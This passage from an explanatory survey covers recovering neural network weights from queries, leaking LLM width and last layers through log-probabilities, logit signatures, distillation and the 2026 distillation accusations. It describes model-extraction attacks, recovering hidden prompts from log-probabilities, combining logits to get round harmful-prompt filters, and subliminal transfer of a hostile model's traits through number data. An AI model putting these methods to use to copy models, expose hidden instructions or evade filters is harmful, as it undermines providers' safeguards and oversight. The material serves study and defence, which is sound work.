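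In September 2026, Ito and colleagues recovered trained networks of this kind from labels alone, knowing only the architecture. They attacked four small classifiers, two trained on handwritten digits and two on pictures of clothing. Each had 784 inputs and either four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The attack recovered every unit except those active on at most 1 per cent of random inputs. After scaling, each recovered set of incoming weights in the hidden layers was within 0.00001 of the original.

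The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5 to 100 per cent of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so agreement on actual pictures could differ. The attack took about 5 billion queries for the networks with four hidden layers and 106 billion for those with six. At a thousand queries per second, the larger attack would take more than three years. The attack also required submitting arbitrary numbers as inputs, which a service that accepts only ordinary image files wouldn't allow.

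High agreement alone would not have proved that the attack found the right weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) used inside information, including the true weights, to build copies of two small networks. The copies matched the originals on 98.9 to 99.9 per cent of inputs. When the researchers withheld the true weights from the search for signs, the attack found the signs less accurately, yet agreement remained high. Ito and colleagues' direct comparison of weights is therefore stronger evidence than agreement.

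### Why language models are harder

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why these methods don't work on commercial language models. The models accept only tokens, so an attacker can't change an input very slightly to see how the output responds. They use activation functions other than ReLU, and they contain attention and other components that the attacks couldn't handle. They are also far larger than any network researchers had recovered, and their outputs have limited precision. The team did recover the last layer of some commercial models with a different method that used log-probabilities.

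Several of these reasons are now weaker. Attention uses softmax, which is smooth and has no bends, but it has other regularities that an attacker can exploit. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) deals with a single head, and Kim and Kim extended the approach to several. They consider a query containing one unusual token and *m* copies of another. A head gives the unusual token a share of its attention equal to

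$$\frac{r}{m+r}$$

where *r* depends on the head's weights. As *m* increases, this share falls at a different rate for each head, so the attacker can work out how much each head contributes to the total. For *H* heads and tokens represented by *d* numbers, recovering everything that is recoverable takes 4*Hd*² − 2*H* + 1 queries, assuming perfectly exact answers. With six heads and eight numbers per token, that is 1,525 queries. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, recovered a model of this size to about 15 decimal places, using ordinary finite-precision arithmetic.

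In December, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) reported a more complete result in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. They recovered a whole transformer block, with attention, normalisation and a feed-forward network, from its final outputs. The largest block they recovered had just over a million parameters, and they needed less than one query for every two parameters. The attack worked even when the block used 16-bit arithmetic, with the copy's outputs off by less than 1 per cent.

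These blocks were synthetic, and the attacker had far more freedom than a customer of a commercial model. The attacker could submit any vectors and read all 256 output numbers, whereas a customer can only choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary and sees only output that has passed through every layer of the model. Zheng and colleagues mention concurrent work by Lin and colleagues that handles several layers, but only in small synthetic models running at very high precision.

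| Network | Layers | Parameters | What the attacker saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (Ito and colleagues) | 4 or 6 hidden | About 14,000 | Labels |
| Transformer block (Zheng and colleagues) | One block | About 1.05 million | All 256 output numbers |
| Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model | 30 | 25.2 billion | Not recovered by querying |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 175 billion | Not recovered by querying |

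The Gemma model has about 24,000 times as many parameters as the largest block that Zheng and colleagues recovered. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, is even larger, and *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that Google's PaLM had 118 layers. Extra layers make recovery harder because errors build up from one layer to the next.

The type of access may matter as much as the model's size. If the number of queries per parameter stayed the same, Zheng and colleagues' attack would need roughly 7 to 12 billion queries to recover a model as large as Gemma, while Ito and colleagues' label-only attack on the six-layer networks would need about 190 million billion. Nobody has shown that either attack would work at that scale, but the comparison suggests that a provider gains a lot by withholding numerical outputs. Many attackers wouldn't need the exact weights, since distillation can produce a useful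 imitation without them.

### Networks that nobody can learn from queries

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can recover every possible network, because some networks compute pseudorandom functions using a key stored in their weights.

An efficient algorithm that could learn any network from queries could also distinguish a pseudorandom function from a truly random one, which no efficient test can do. Someone could run the algorithm on a black box containing either a network that computes a pseudorandom function or a source of truly random answers, fixed in advance for each input, and then test the resulting copy on new inputs. The copy would predict the network's answers correctly but could only guess at the random ones. The network's answers might still be consistent with only one key, but finding that key would take too long.

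However, putting a cipher into a network doesn't automatically hide the cipher's key. Ciphers work on bits, but a network may also accept fractions. The threshold gates described earlier, each built from two ReLU units, output only 0 or 1 when they count whole bits. An input of 0.5 can make a gate output a value between 0 and 1, which may reveal information the cipher was supposed to hide. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to implement cryptography securely in neural networks. The networks in the 2022 paper on noise-free learning are hard to learn even though they accept fractions.

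It's unclear how closely trained models resemble these constructions, but the evidence from small networks suggests that they don't. Label-only outputs and smooth activation functions both looked like barriers until someone found a way past them. Ito and colleagues found trained networks harder to attack than randomly initialised ones, because the weights of different units often point in similar directions and the deeper layers show fewer combinations of active units. But these features only made the attack more resource-intensive and error-prone, and didn't hide the weights the way a cipher hides its key.

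Trained networks may also be easier to learn because a learning algorithm produced them. This is a good reason to expect that someone could train another model to do the same task, but a much weaker reason to expect that they could recover the original weights, which also depend on the random starting values and the order of the training data.

Large language models may also contain small parts that behave like the safe in the impossibility proof. For example, a model might have memorised a private document that it reproduces only when prompted with the document's first 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible openings of that length. An attacker who didn't know the document would have almost no chance of guessing the right one, so their copy could match the original on every prompt they tried and still lack the memorised text.

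## What a language model's output probabilities reveal

The attacks on small networks start at the input and work inwards, and nobody has completed one on a commercial language model. The last layer is easier to reach because only the softmax function separates it from the output. Every set of log-probabilities that an API returns therefore contains information about that layer. In 2024, researchers showed that enough of these log-probabilities reveal a model's width and, with one unavoidable ambiguity, the last layer itself.

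### Scores confined to a narrow space

At its final step, a language model turns *h* hidden numbers into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. There are far more tokens than hidden numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently. Suppose a model has three tokens and two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*, and its last layer is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\\a+b\end{pmatrix}$$

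The third logit always equals the sum of the first two, so the model can produce the logits (2, 1, 3) but not (2, 1, 5), whatever the prompt and however many layers come before the last one. If we plot each output as a point in three dimensions, all the possible outputs lie on one plane.

Someone without access to the weights can find this sheet from the outputs. Suppose three prompts give the logits (2, 1, 3), (1, 4, 5) and (5, 6, 11). The third set is the second plus twice the first, so it adds no new direction, and no later output will add one either. The number of independent directions in a collection of outputs is called its rank, which here is two, the same as the number of hidden numbers.

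Carlini and colleagues give the general result. If the columns of a table *Q* are the logits for *n* prompts, then

$$\mathrm{rank}(Q)\le h$$

The rank of *Q* can't exceed *h*, because *Q* is the last layer's weight table *W* multiplied by a table of hidden states, and *W* has only *h* columns. The rank equals *h* if the prompts produce hidden states that vary in all *h* directions and the last layer keeps those directions distinct. If the width is 4,096, then once an outsider has collected 4,096 linearly independent outputs, every further output is a weighted sum of them.

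Computers round their numbers, so in practice no output is an exact combination of the others. Researchers instead calculate the collection's singular values, which measure how far it extends in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the sharpest drop came at 2,047. Carlini and colleagues got within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tested. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but came out at 757 because it effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

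Most APIs that reveal scores return log-probabilities instead of logits. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) proved in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the same limit applies to log-probabilities. Subtracting the average log-probability removes the constant by which log-probabilities differ from logits, but it also loses one dimension. In the toy model this would hide the constraint, because two numbers are enough to describe any set of probabilities for three tokens. A real vocabulary exceeds the model's width by tens of thousands, so losing one dimension does not hide the constraint.

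### The last layer in unknown coordinates

The same outputs reveal the last layer's weights, but not in the coordinates that the model uses. Suppose a second model stores the sum and the difference of *a* and *b*. Where the first model's hidden state is (2, 1), the second model's is (3, 1), and a different last layer turns it into the same logits:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

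The two models give identical answers to every prompt. More generally, the last layer can be multiplied by any invertible *h* × *h* table *G* if the hidden state is multiplied by the inverse of *G*:

$$W\,g(p)=(W G)\,(G^{-1}g(p))$$

An attacker therefore gets *WG* and cannot determine *G* from the logits. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can recover *W* exactly from the logits of a transformer with residual connections, the standard design in which each layer adds its result to a running total.

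The last layer of LLaMA 65B has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4 per cent of the model's 65 billion parameters. The unknown table *G* accounts for about 67 million numbers, so the queries determine only about 195 million, or 0.3 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to continue into the layers below, because the calculation there is no longer linear.

Rounding could in principle remove the ambiguity. Companies often store each weight of a large model in just 4 or 8 bits, which leaves only 16 or 256 possible values. Infinitely many tables *WG* fit the logits, but only one should consist entirely of permitted values. Finding that table is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Similar problems are the basis of some modern cryptography. Carlini and colleagues caution that particular cases may still be easy.

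### What OpenAI's models gave away in 2024

The attack needs at least *h* logits for each prompt, far more than any commercial API returned. But a customer who could see the top five log-probabilities and raise the logits of chosen tokens could bring any token into the top five and read its score. By repeating this over many requests, the customer could assemble the complete list of scores.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models.

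| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked the team not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The team also recovered the complete last layers of ada and babbage for less than $20 in total. It didn't extract the newer models' last layers, to keep their weights secure. After the team allowed for the unknown table *G*, the recovered weights were typically off by 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. On the open models, the typical error ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006, whereas randomly initialised weights would have been off by about 0.02.

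Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and saw the singular values drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make a model look wider than it is. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference. Most known transformers of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they also guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters per token. The parameter guess is much less certain than the width measurement, since a mixture-of-experts model of the same width could have many more parameters in total.

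The two teams also disagreed about what providers should do. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model, and that providers didn't need to change their APIs. Carlini and colleagues agreed that the stolen layer had no immediate practical use, but worked with the companies on defences. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

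One defence Carlini and colleagues considered is to refuse requests that combine adjusted logits with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive but doesn't stop it. Their best method without log-probabilities took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the API returned the top five log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this kind of inefficiency as a defence. Removing the adjustment feature would have worked better, as Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, but customers use the feature for things like blocking unwanted words.

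A provider can also make the measurement misleading. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 numbers wide, when its real width was 768, by adding extra columns to its last layer and feeding them random noise. The noise was too faint to affect the model's predictions noticeably. An outsider who measures a commercial model's width can't rule out that the provider has done something similar.

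### What interfaces return now

Fewer models return log-probabilities than in 2024. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compared ways of measuring a model's confidence, but only on OpenAI's models, because the comparison required log-probabilities. Anthropic's Claude models had never returned them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro does not. The newest OpenAI model in the comparison was GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's API reference still lists log-probabilities as an option.

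APIs that return log-probabilities usually give them for at most 20 candidate tokens. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), which proposes a watermark that depends on log-probabilities, found this limit in OpenAI's and Google's documentation. The documentation isn't a reliable guide to what each model returns. In an OpenAI forum thread titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, customers report that requests to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed whenever they asked for more than one candidate token. Customers also report the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

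Twenty log-probabilities per prompt are far too few to measure a width in the thousands, unless the customer can also choose which tokens appear. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that customers could still do this in 2025 for a handful of OpenAI models, through workarounds. No published method can carry out the 2024 measurement on a model that returns only text and offers no control over the logits.

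### An ellipse that identifies the model

A model's outputs occupy only part of the flat sheet. Nearly every modern language model normalises the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer. The normalised hidden states therefore lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches and rotates into a high-dimensional ellipse.

In the toy model, normalisation would mean that *a*² + *b*² = 1. The possible outputs then include (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 1.4), which all lie on a tilted ellipse on the sheet. The point (2, 1, 3) is on the sheet but not on the ellipse, so the model can no longer produce it.

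Both shapes can act as a signature that lets someone check whether a set of log-probabilities came from a particular model. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that the flat space alone is distinctive. An output from one saved version of a small Pythia model fitted that version's space, but not the spaces of the versions saved just before and after it. However, the flat space is easy to forge, because anyone who has collected enough outputs to find the toy model's sheet can invent a new point on it, such as (5, 5, 10).

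To forge a point on the ellipse, an attacker would apparently have to work out the ellipse first. In *d* dimensions, the equation of an ellipse has

$$\frac{d(d+3)}{2}$$

unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation. The toy model needs five outputs. A model with a width of 4,096 needs about 8.4 million, compared with about 4,096 for the flat space. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with a width of 8,192 and the prices of GPT-4 Turbo, the bill would exceed $16 million.

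Solving the equations is harder still. The best known method that always gives an ellipse takes time proportional to the sixth power of the width. The team timed it on 64 processors for widths up to 256. A typical model with 70 billion parameters has a width of 8,192, which is 32 times larger, so the calculation would take about a billion times longer. The team extrapolated to thousands of years, but warned that this is only a rough estimate. The method also needs memory proportional to the fourth power of the width, so they couldn't speed it up with GPUs.

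These obstacles don't apply to tiny models. The team recovered the ellipse of a language model with a million parameters and a width of 64, and its stretch, rotation and offset closely matched the real ones. Recovering a larger model's ellipse would also roughly halve the number of unknowns in *G*, since only rotations and reflections of the hidden state leave a sphere unchanged. However, the same obstacles make this infeasible.

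Someone who knows a model's ellipse can easily check whether an output came from that model by reversing the stretching and rotation and seeing whether the result has the right length. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models (Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss). They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' flat spaces, as a forger would. The outputs still lay closest to the ellipse of the model that had produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The test could also distinguish the final version of Olmo 2 from the version saved just before it.

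They compare the ellipse to the secret key in a message authentication code, a cryptographic tag that proves who sent a message. A provider could give the ellipse to a trusted third party, who could confirm that an output came from the model without seeing the prompt or the rest of the weights.

This scheme is much less secure than real cryptography. The work needed to find the ellipse grows as a power of the model's width, not exponentially, and nobody has proved that a forger needs the ellipse. A forger could also save genuine outputs and string them together into a text the model never wrote. The check requires log-probabilities for far more than 20 tokens, and anyone who wants to hide where an output came from can alter the numbers.

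### Patterns across whole sequences

The flat space and the ellipse both result from the last steps of the calculation and concern only the next token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) looks for a similar restriction on longer texts. It uses a large table in which each row is an opening passage and each column is a possible continuation followed by one candidate token. For the row "She unlocked the" and the column "door and saw a" followed by "dog", the entry is the logit for "dog" after "She unlocked the door and saw a".

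Golowich and colleagues found that a table of much lower rank could approximate this table of scores well. This held for models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, and for Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The property is called low logit rank. The last layer doesn't force the table to have a low rank, because it limits the scores after any one continuation to *h* directions, but those directions could differ across 10,000 continuations.

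They measured it by how quickly the singular values shrink. The *i*-th value was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{i^{\alpha}}$$

and the important threshold is α = 0.5. Above it, some fixed rank is enough for any chosen level of accuracy, however large the table becomes. Below it, the required rank grows with the table. OLMo-7B had an α of about 0.54, and most of the other tables also came out slightly above 0.5. Before any training, the smaller OLMo-1B had an α of 0.37, so the pattern comes from learning language and not from the architecture.

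A complete table would have a row for every possible text, which is far too many to compute. As the tables grew to about 10,000 rows, α stayed almost the same, which is reasonable evidence that the pattern continues. But the measured values are so close to the threshold that a small drift in larger tables would change the conclusion.

Low logit rank means that the rows of the table are nearly combinations of one another, so the model's response to one prompt is nearly a combination of its responses to others. Golowich and colleagues took a passage from Wikipedia and continued it using only OLMo-1B's logits for prompts made of scrambled words. The continuations were less accurate than the model's own, but they clearly reflected the original passage and matched the model better than an earlier saved version of it did. The researchers suggest that someone might use this to get around filters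 that block harmful prompts. In their experiment, though, finding the right combination had required querying the model on the original passage, which a filter would presumably block if the passage were harmful.

### What someone could learn from the logits

If a few thousand rows nearly determine all the others, someone might be able to learn the whole table from a manageable number of queries. Golowich and colleagues proved that this is possible for models whose logit rank is exactly *d*. Such a model is equivalent to a simple recurrent network that keeps *d* hidden numbers and multiplies them, each time it reads a token, by a matrix of weights that depends on the token and its position. An efficient algorithm can learn a network of this kind that generates texts with nearly the same probabilities as the original model.

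Real models have low logit rank only approximately. In December 2025, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, by the same three researchers, extended the theorem to approximate cases. Their algorithm keeps a small set of reference prompts and predicts the logits after any other text by combining the logits after those prompts. It then tests its predictions on continuations sampled from the model. If a prediction fails, the algorithm adds that continuation to the set it must get right and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction that the algorithm hadn't accounted for, and there are only about *d* directions, so the predictions soon stop failing.

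Access to logits greatly affects what can be learned about a model. Even a model with a logit rank of 2 can contain a problem called noisy parity, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn from randomly sampled text. The earlier *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that sampled continuations of chosen prompts are enough to learn a model when its table of probabilities, rather than logits, has a low rank. This covers hidden Markov models, an old and much simpler kind of language model, but Golowich and colleagues consider such models too simple to produce meaningful language.

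Samples reveal too little because unlikely tokens matter when someone combines logits. Suppose one prompt gives two tokens the logits 40 and 0, and another gives them 40 and 20. Someone who sampled a million replies to each would almost certainly see only the first token. But if a combination divides both sets of logits by 40, the first token's probability becomes 73 per cent for the first prompt and 62 per cent for the second. The original logits contain that difference, so a provider that withholds them removes the information this algorithm relies on.

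The theorem makes two assumptions that commercial models don't currently satisfy. It assumes that the learner can submit any sequence of tokens and see the score of every token in the vocabulary, far more than the 20 that some APIs return. It also assumes that the approximation improves quickly as the rank increases, with an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{d^{C}}$$

for some sufficiently large constant *C*. When Golowich and colleagues measured a version of OLMo 2 with a billion parameters, the exponent was about 0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank 1,024 times higher. They regard their assumption as realistic apart from the exponent, but this is a large exception, and it means that the guarantee doesn't cover the model they measured.

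Even if a model met both assumptions, the algorithm would produce a different program that generates similar text, and wouldn't recover the model's weights, architecture or width. The guarantee covers only the overall distribution of texts, so the copy may be wrong about prompts that the original model would hardly ever generate itself, such as the opening of a memorised document.

The researchers tried a simplified version of their algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters trained on children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy generated readable but odd sentences about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". This shows that the approach can learn grammar from logits, but it is far from reproducing a commercial model.

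### Traces of an image in the top scores

Output probabilities also contain information about the model's input, including parts that the question didn't mention. In *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Apple measured how much of this information reaches the output. They showed images to three open models that accept both pictures and text, and asked for a one-word answer on whether a particular object was present. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict other facts about the image from either the model's activations or its highest logits.

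Many of the images were computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. If the question was "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", a probe might have to tell whether the sphere was metal or rubber. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with accuracy averaged over the possible answers:

| What the probe could see | Colour | Material | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 12% | 50% | 50% |
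| Activations at the best layer | 85% | 84% | 89% |
| Roughly 500 to 600 of the highest logits | 85% | 82% | 87% |
| Only the top 20 logits for each question | 48% | 61% | 67% |

The probes did almost as well with several hundred logits as with the activations. The questions sometimes mentioned the object's colour, material or size, which made those properties easier to recover, but the probes also beat chance on properties that weren't mentioned. The logits for "yes" and "no" revealed very little on their own, and a probe given only those two identified the colour just 14 per cent of the time.

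Probes recovered less information about objects that the question never mentioned. A probe's estimate of how many other objects were in the scene was off by an average of 0.6 with Qwen's activations, 0.84 with several hundred logits and 1.55 with the top 20, compared with 2 for guessing. In ordinary photographs, probes could tell whether a person was present with 93 or 94 per cent accuracy from the activations, depending on the model, 90 to 92 per cent from several hundred logits, and 58 to 62 per cent from the top 20. Chance was 50 per cent.

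Fedzechkina and colleagues chose the limit of 20 to match what commercial APIs return, and they conclude that such APIs expose enough to recover unqueried information. An accuracy of 58 per cent is of little use for a single photograph. But the probes didn't need much data. On two of the tasks, they beat chance with as few as 100 queries and improved little after about 5,000.

Someone who supplied the image learns nothing new about it this way. The leak matters when people who weren't meant to see the input can see the scores, for example if a company publishes a model's confidence scores for private photographs. Text inputs carry a similar risk. Finlayson and colleagues cite other researchers who trained models to reconstruct a prompt from the log-probabilities that followed it. This could expose a provider's hidden instructions.

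Researchers studying a closed model can use the scores as a partial substitute for its activations. The scores can show that the model encoded information about a person in the background of a photograph, even though its answer was only "yes". But a successful probe shows only that the information was present, not that the model used it to produce its answer. To test that, a researcher would have to change the activations and see whether the answer changed, which requires access to the model itself.

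## Copying a model's behaviour through distillation

A competitor who wants to match a closed model can use distillation, which means sending the model questions, saving the text of its answers, and training their own model on them. The competitor has little use for the closed model's exact weights and can manage without log-probabilities. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the common terms "teacher" for the model that answers and "student" for the model that learns from it.

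Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight models. Some companies, including OpenAI, also offer customers tools for authorised distillation. The current dispute is about adversarial distillation, which means copying a model without its developer's permission.

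### How a student learns from answers

Training adjusts the student's weights θ to make the teacher's answers more probable. With *N* questions *qᵢ* and the teacher's answers *yᵢ*, it tries to minimise

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid q_i)$$

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each answer.

Suppose the teacher completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", "Lyon" or "a", and their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Someone who asks 1,000 times will get "Paris" about 867 times, "Lyon" 117 times and "a" 16 times. A student that assigns all three equal probability has a loss of about 1.10 on these answers. The loss is lowest, at about 0.44, when the student's probabilities match the frequencies of the answers. The student has then learned the teacher's probabilities for this prompt from text alone.

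The formula contains the teacher's answers but not its weights or number of layers, so the teacher and student can have completely different designs. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters as a teacher. One of the students was Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from another company and is about a fiftieth of the size.

A student can also learn to answer questions that nobody asked the teacher. If the data contains thousands of worked multiplications, a small network can fit them better by learning to multiply than by memorising each one, and the method then works on new numbers. Developers have usually trained the student on trillions of tokens of text before distillation, so the teacher's answers mainly build on abilities the student already has.

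In some distillation, the teacher model writes practice tasks or grades the student's work, and the student learns by trial and error instead of imitating the teacher's answers. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that rivals also used its Claude models in both these ways.

The copy is usually accurate but not faithful, which is enough for a rival who wants, say, a good programming model. The original weights never leave the developer's servers, but the rival now has a model with the abilities that keeping those weights secret was meant to protect.

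### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When the teacher and student are closely related, distillation can transfer more than the text appears to contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything else. They then trained another copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Numbers from a model that hadn't received the instruction had no such effect.

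Harmful traits also spread this way. The team trained a teacher to write insecure code, which made it hostile in other ways too. The teacher passed on some of that hostility through numbers, even though the team had removed those with sinister associations, such as 666.

A network with two weights can show how this can happen. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on *w₁* + *w₂*, while its preference for owls depends only on *w₁*. The teacher's *w₁* has risen by 1, and so has the sum. A student that starts from the original weights and trains only on the numbers has to raise its own sum by 1. The data doesn't show which weight changed, so training raises both by a half. The student's preference for owls therefore increases half as much as the teacher's did, although the data never mentioned owls.

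Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If both models start from the same weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, because the weights that affected the numbers in one had no particular connection with owls in the other. It did occur between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the team suspected had started from the same weights. If a rival trains its own base model on a closed model's replies, that model therefore probably wouldn't pick up hidden traits this way. A model trained on the output of another version of the same model might, and its developer couldn't rule this out by reading the data.

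### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

Suppose a model finds a bug in a 10,000-line program and fixes it by changing two lines. Another model trained on only those two lines would learn little about finding bugs. The reasoning behind the fix is much more useful for training, because it shows which explanations the first model considered, how it tested them and why it abandoned the wrong ones.

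A student model trained only on final answers has to learn to go directly from problem to solution, which it may not be able to do. Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer solve problems that it seems unable to solve in a single pass. Full reasoning breaks the solution into small steps, and the student can learn from each one.

This makes a reasoning model's chain of thought a valuable secret in itself. Because it is text, the model can repeat it in a reply, which it can't easily do with its weights. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes the chain of thought as an internal record of how the model works through a task, and says it can reveal information that the final answer leaves out.

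*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks, using either a teacher's exact reasoning or high-level summaries of it. Students trained on the exact reasoning did better, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning. This supports hiding the exact reasoning, although OpenAI, which ran the comparison, also has a commercial reason to hide it.

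### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Google reported that a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests trying to copy it, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying American models. The Decoder reports both complaints in *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

Anthropic made much larger claims on 23 February, saying that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according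 to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

The US government took up the accusation in April. In a memo reported on by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described coordinated campaigns using tens of thousands of accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

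| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic in February | What the US agencies alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Used several American models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Used GPT-4o for Kimi-K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi-K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Copied reasoning and programming skills for M2 |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Improved its models' programming and customer-service skills |
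| StepFun | Not accused | Improved Step 4's programming and its ability to act as an agent |
| Z.AI | Not accused | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 |

On 30 September, OpenAI described a separate campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. It noticed the first signs at the start of July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by 28 July, when it says it stopped the operation, the number of users had reached 15,000. The operators didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but said it couldn't tell whether all the activity was connected.

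In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) also accused Zhipu, which the US agencies call Z.AI, of distilling the cybersecurity skills of leading American models.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique. This reply came from the government, not the accused companies. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports asking Moonshot for comment but includes no response from the company.

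### How strong is the evidence?

The accusers have published different amounts of support for their claims. Anthropic said that it had identified all three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. It also said that it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. Outsiders can't check these claims without the underlying records, but the claims are specific enough for the accused companies to dispute in detail. OpenAI's case against Moonshot is harder to assess. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for it, and OpenAI declined to add any "for security reasons".

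The agencies' advisory says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two models on the list, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that, in August and September 2025. Neither could have helped to train the original R1, which the advisory itself dates to early 2025. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, so the dates may be wrong rather than the accusation, but the mistake makes the list less reliable as evidence. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had already published.

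Evidence that the campaigns took place doesn't show how much they helped. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Anthropic says that Chinese companies' recent advances "depend in significant part" on American models. It uses this claim to argue that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show that export controls on advanced chips have failed. Anthropic has a stake in defending that argument, and the Chinese government in denying it.

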